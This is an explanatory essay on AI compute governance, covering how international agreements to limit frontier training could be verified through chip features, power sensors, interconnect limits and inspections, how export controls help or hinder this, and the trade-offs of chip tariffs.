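An agreement to limit frontier training would require more of compute governance than export controls do, because each side would have to convince the other that it wasn't cheating. According to Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, inspectors must confirm both that the declared data centres are doing what their owners report and that nobody has a large undeclared one.

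Whistleblowers, staff interviews and espionage would cover both problems. For the declared sites, the paper describes security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure power use. A power sensor, for example, shows roughly how much computing a site has done. If the owner accounts for only 60% of it, inspectors can ask about the rest. They could check the part the owner does account for by rerunning a sample of it on a small cluster that both sides trust.

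*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, adds limits on how fast chips can exchange data. A cluster with slow links could still serve users but would be bad at large-scale training. DeepSeek's success with the H800, a chip with slowed links, suggests that a treaty would need to cut link speeds much further.

Much of this equipment doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that determined states could get around the chip features and sensors until researchers solve a long list of problems. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start sooner, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

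Export controls both help and hinder these prospects. The records that Nvidia and BIS now collect would help inspectors find undeclared sites. But those records don't cover the chips that Huawei makes with Chinese parts, and if China made millions of its own chips, it would have to open its factories to inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes what that might involve, including cameras, stock audits and interviews with employees. It also considers export controls shared by all parties to an agreement, and finds it hard to design controls that would still work if a country later decided to leave.

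Baker and colleagues suggest that verifying how chips are used could eventually replace some bans. If a seller could prove how a customer used its chips, the United States could allow civilian uses in China and forbid only the dangerous ones. At present, the United States has to base its decisions on who the buyer is because it can't observe how the chips are used.

### Tariffs as a governance tool

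Which developers a tariff stops depends on what they are willing to pay, which has little to do with how dangerous their work is. A 25% duty on chips and servers would add about $1.2 billion to the cost of a cluster like GPT-6 Astra's, based on CCIA's cost shares. A reckless company with rich investors would pay it, but a careful startup might not be able to, and a university lab that studies how models fail would have to buy fewer chips. An American import tariff also doesn't restrict foreign rivals.

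Tariffs have some advantages. Customs officers don't need to judge anyone's intentions, and importers have to declare what they bring in, which gives the government a record of large purchases. Tariffs also raise considerable revenue compared with the cost of enforcement. A 25% duty on $1 billion of chips raises $250 million, more than BIS's budget in 2025.

A government could link a tariff to risk by exempting buyers that accept inspections or report their training runs. The conditions for the exemption would then regulate developers, and officials would need location checks, customer records and inspectors to decide who qualified. A developer rich enough to pay the tariff could still refuse all of these checks.
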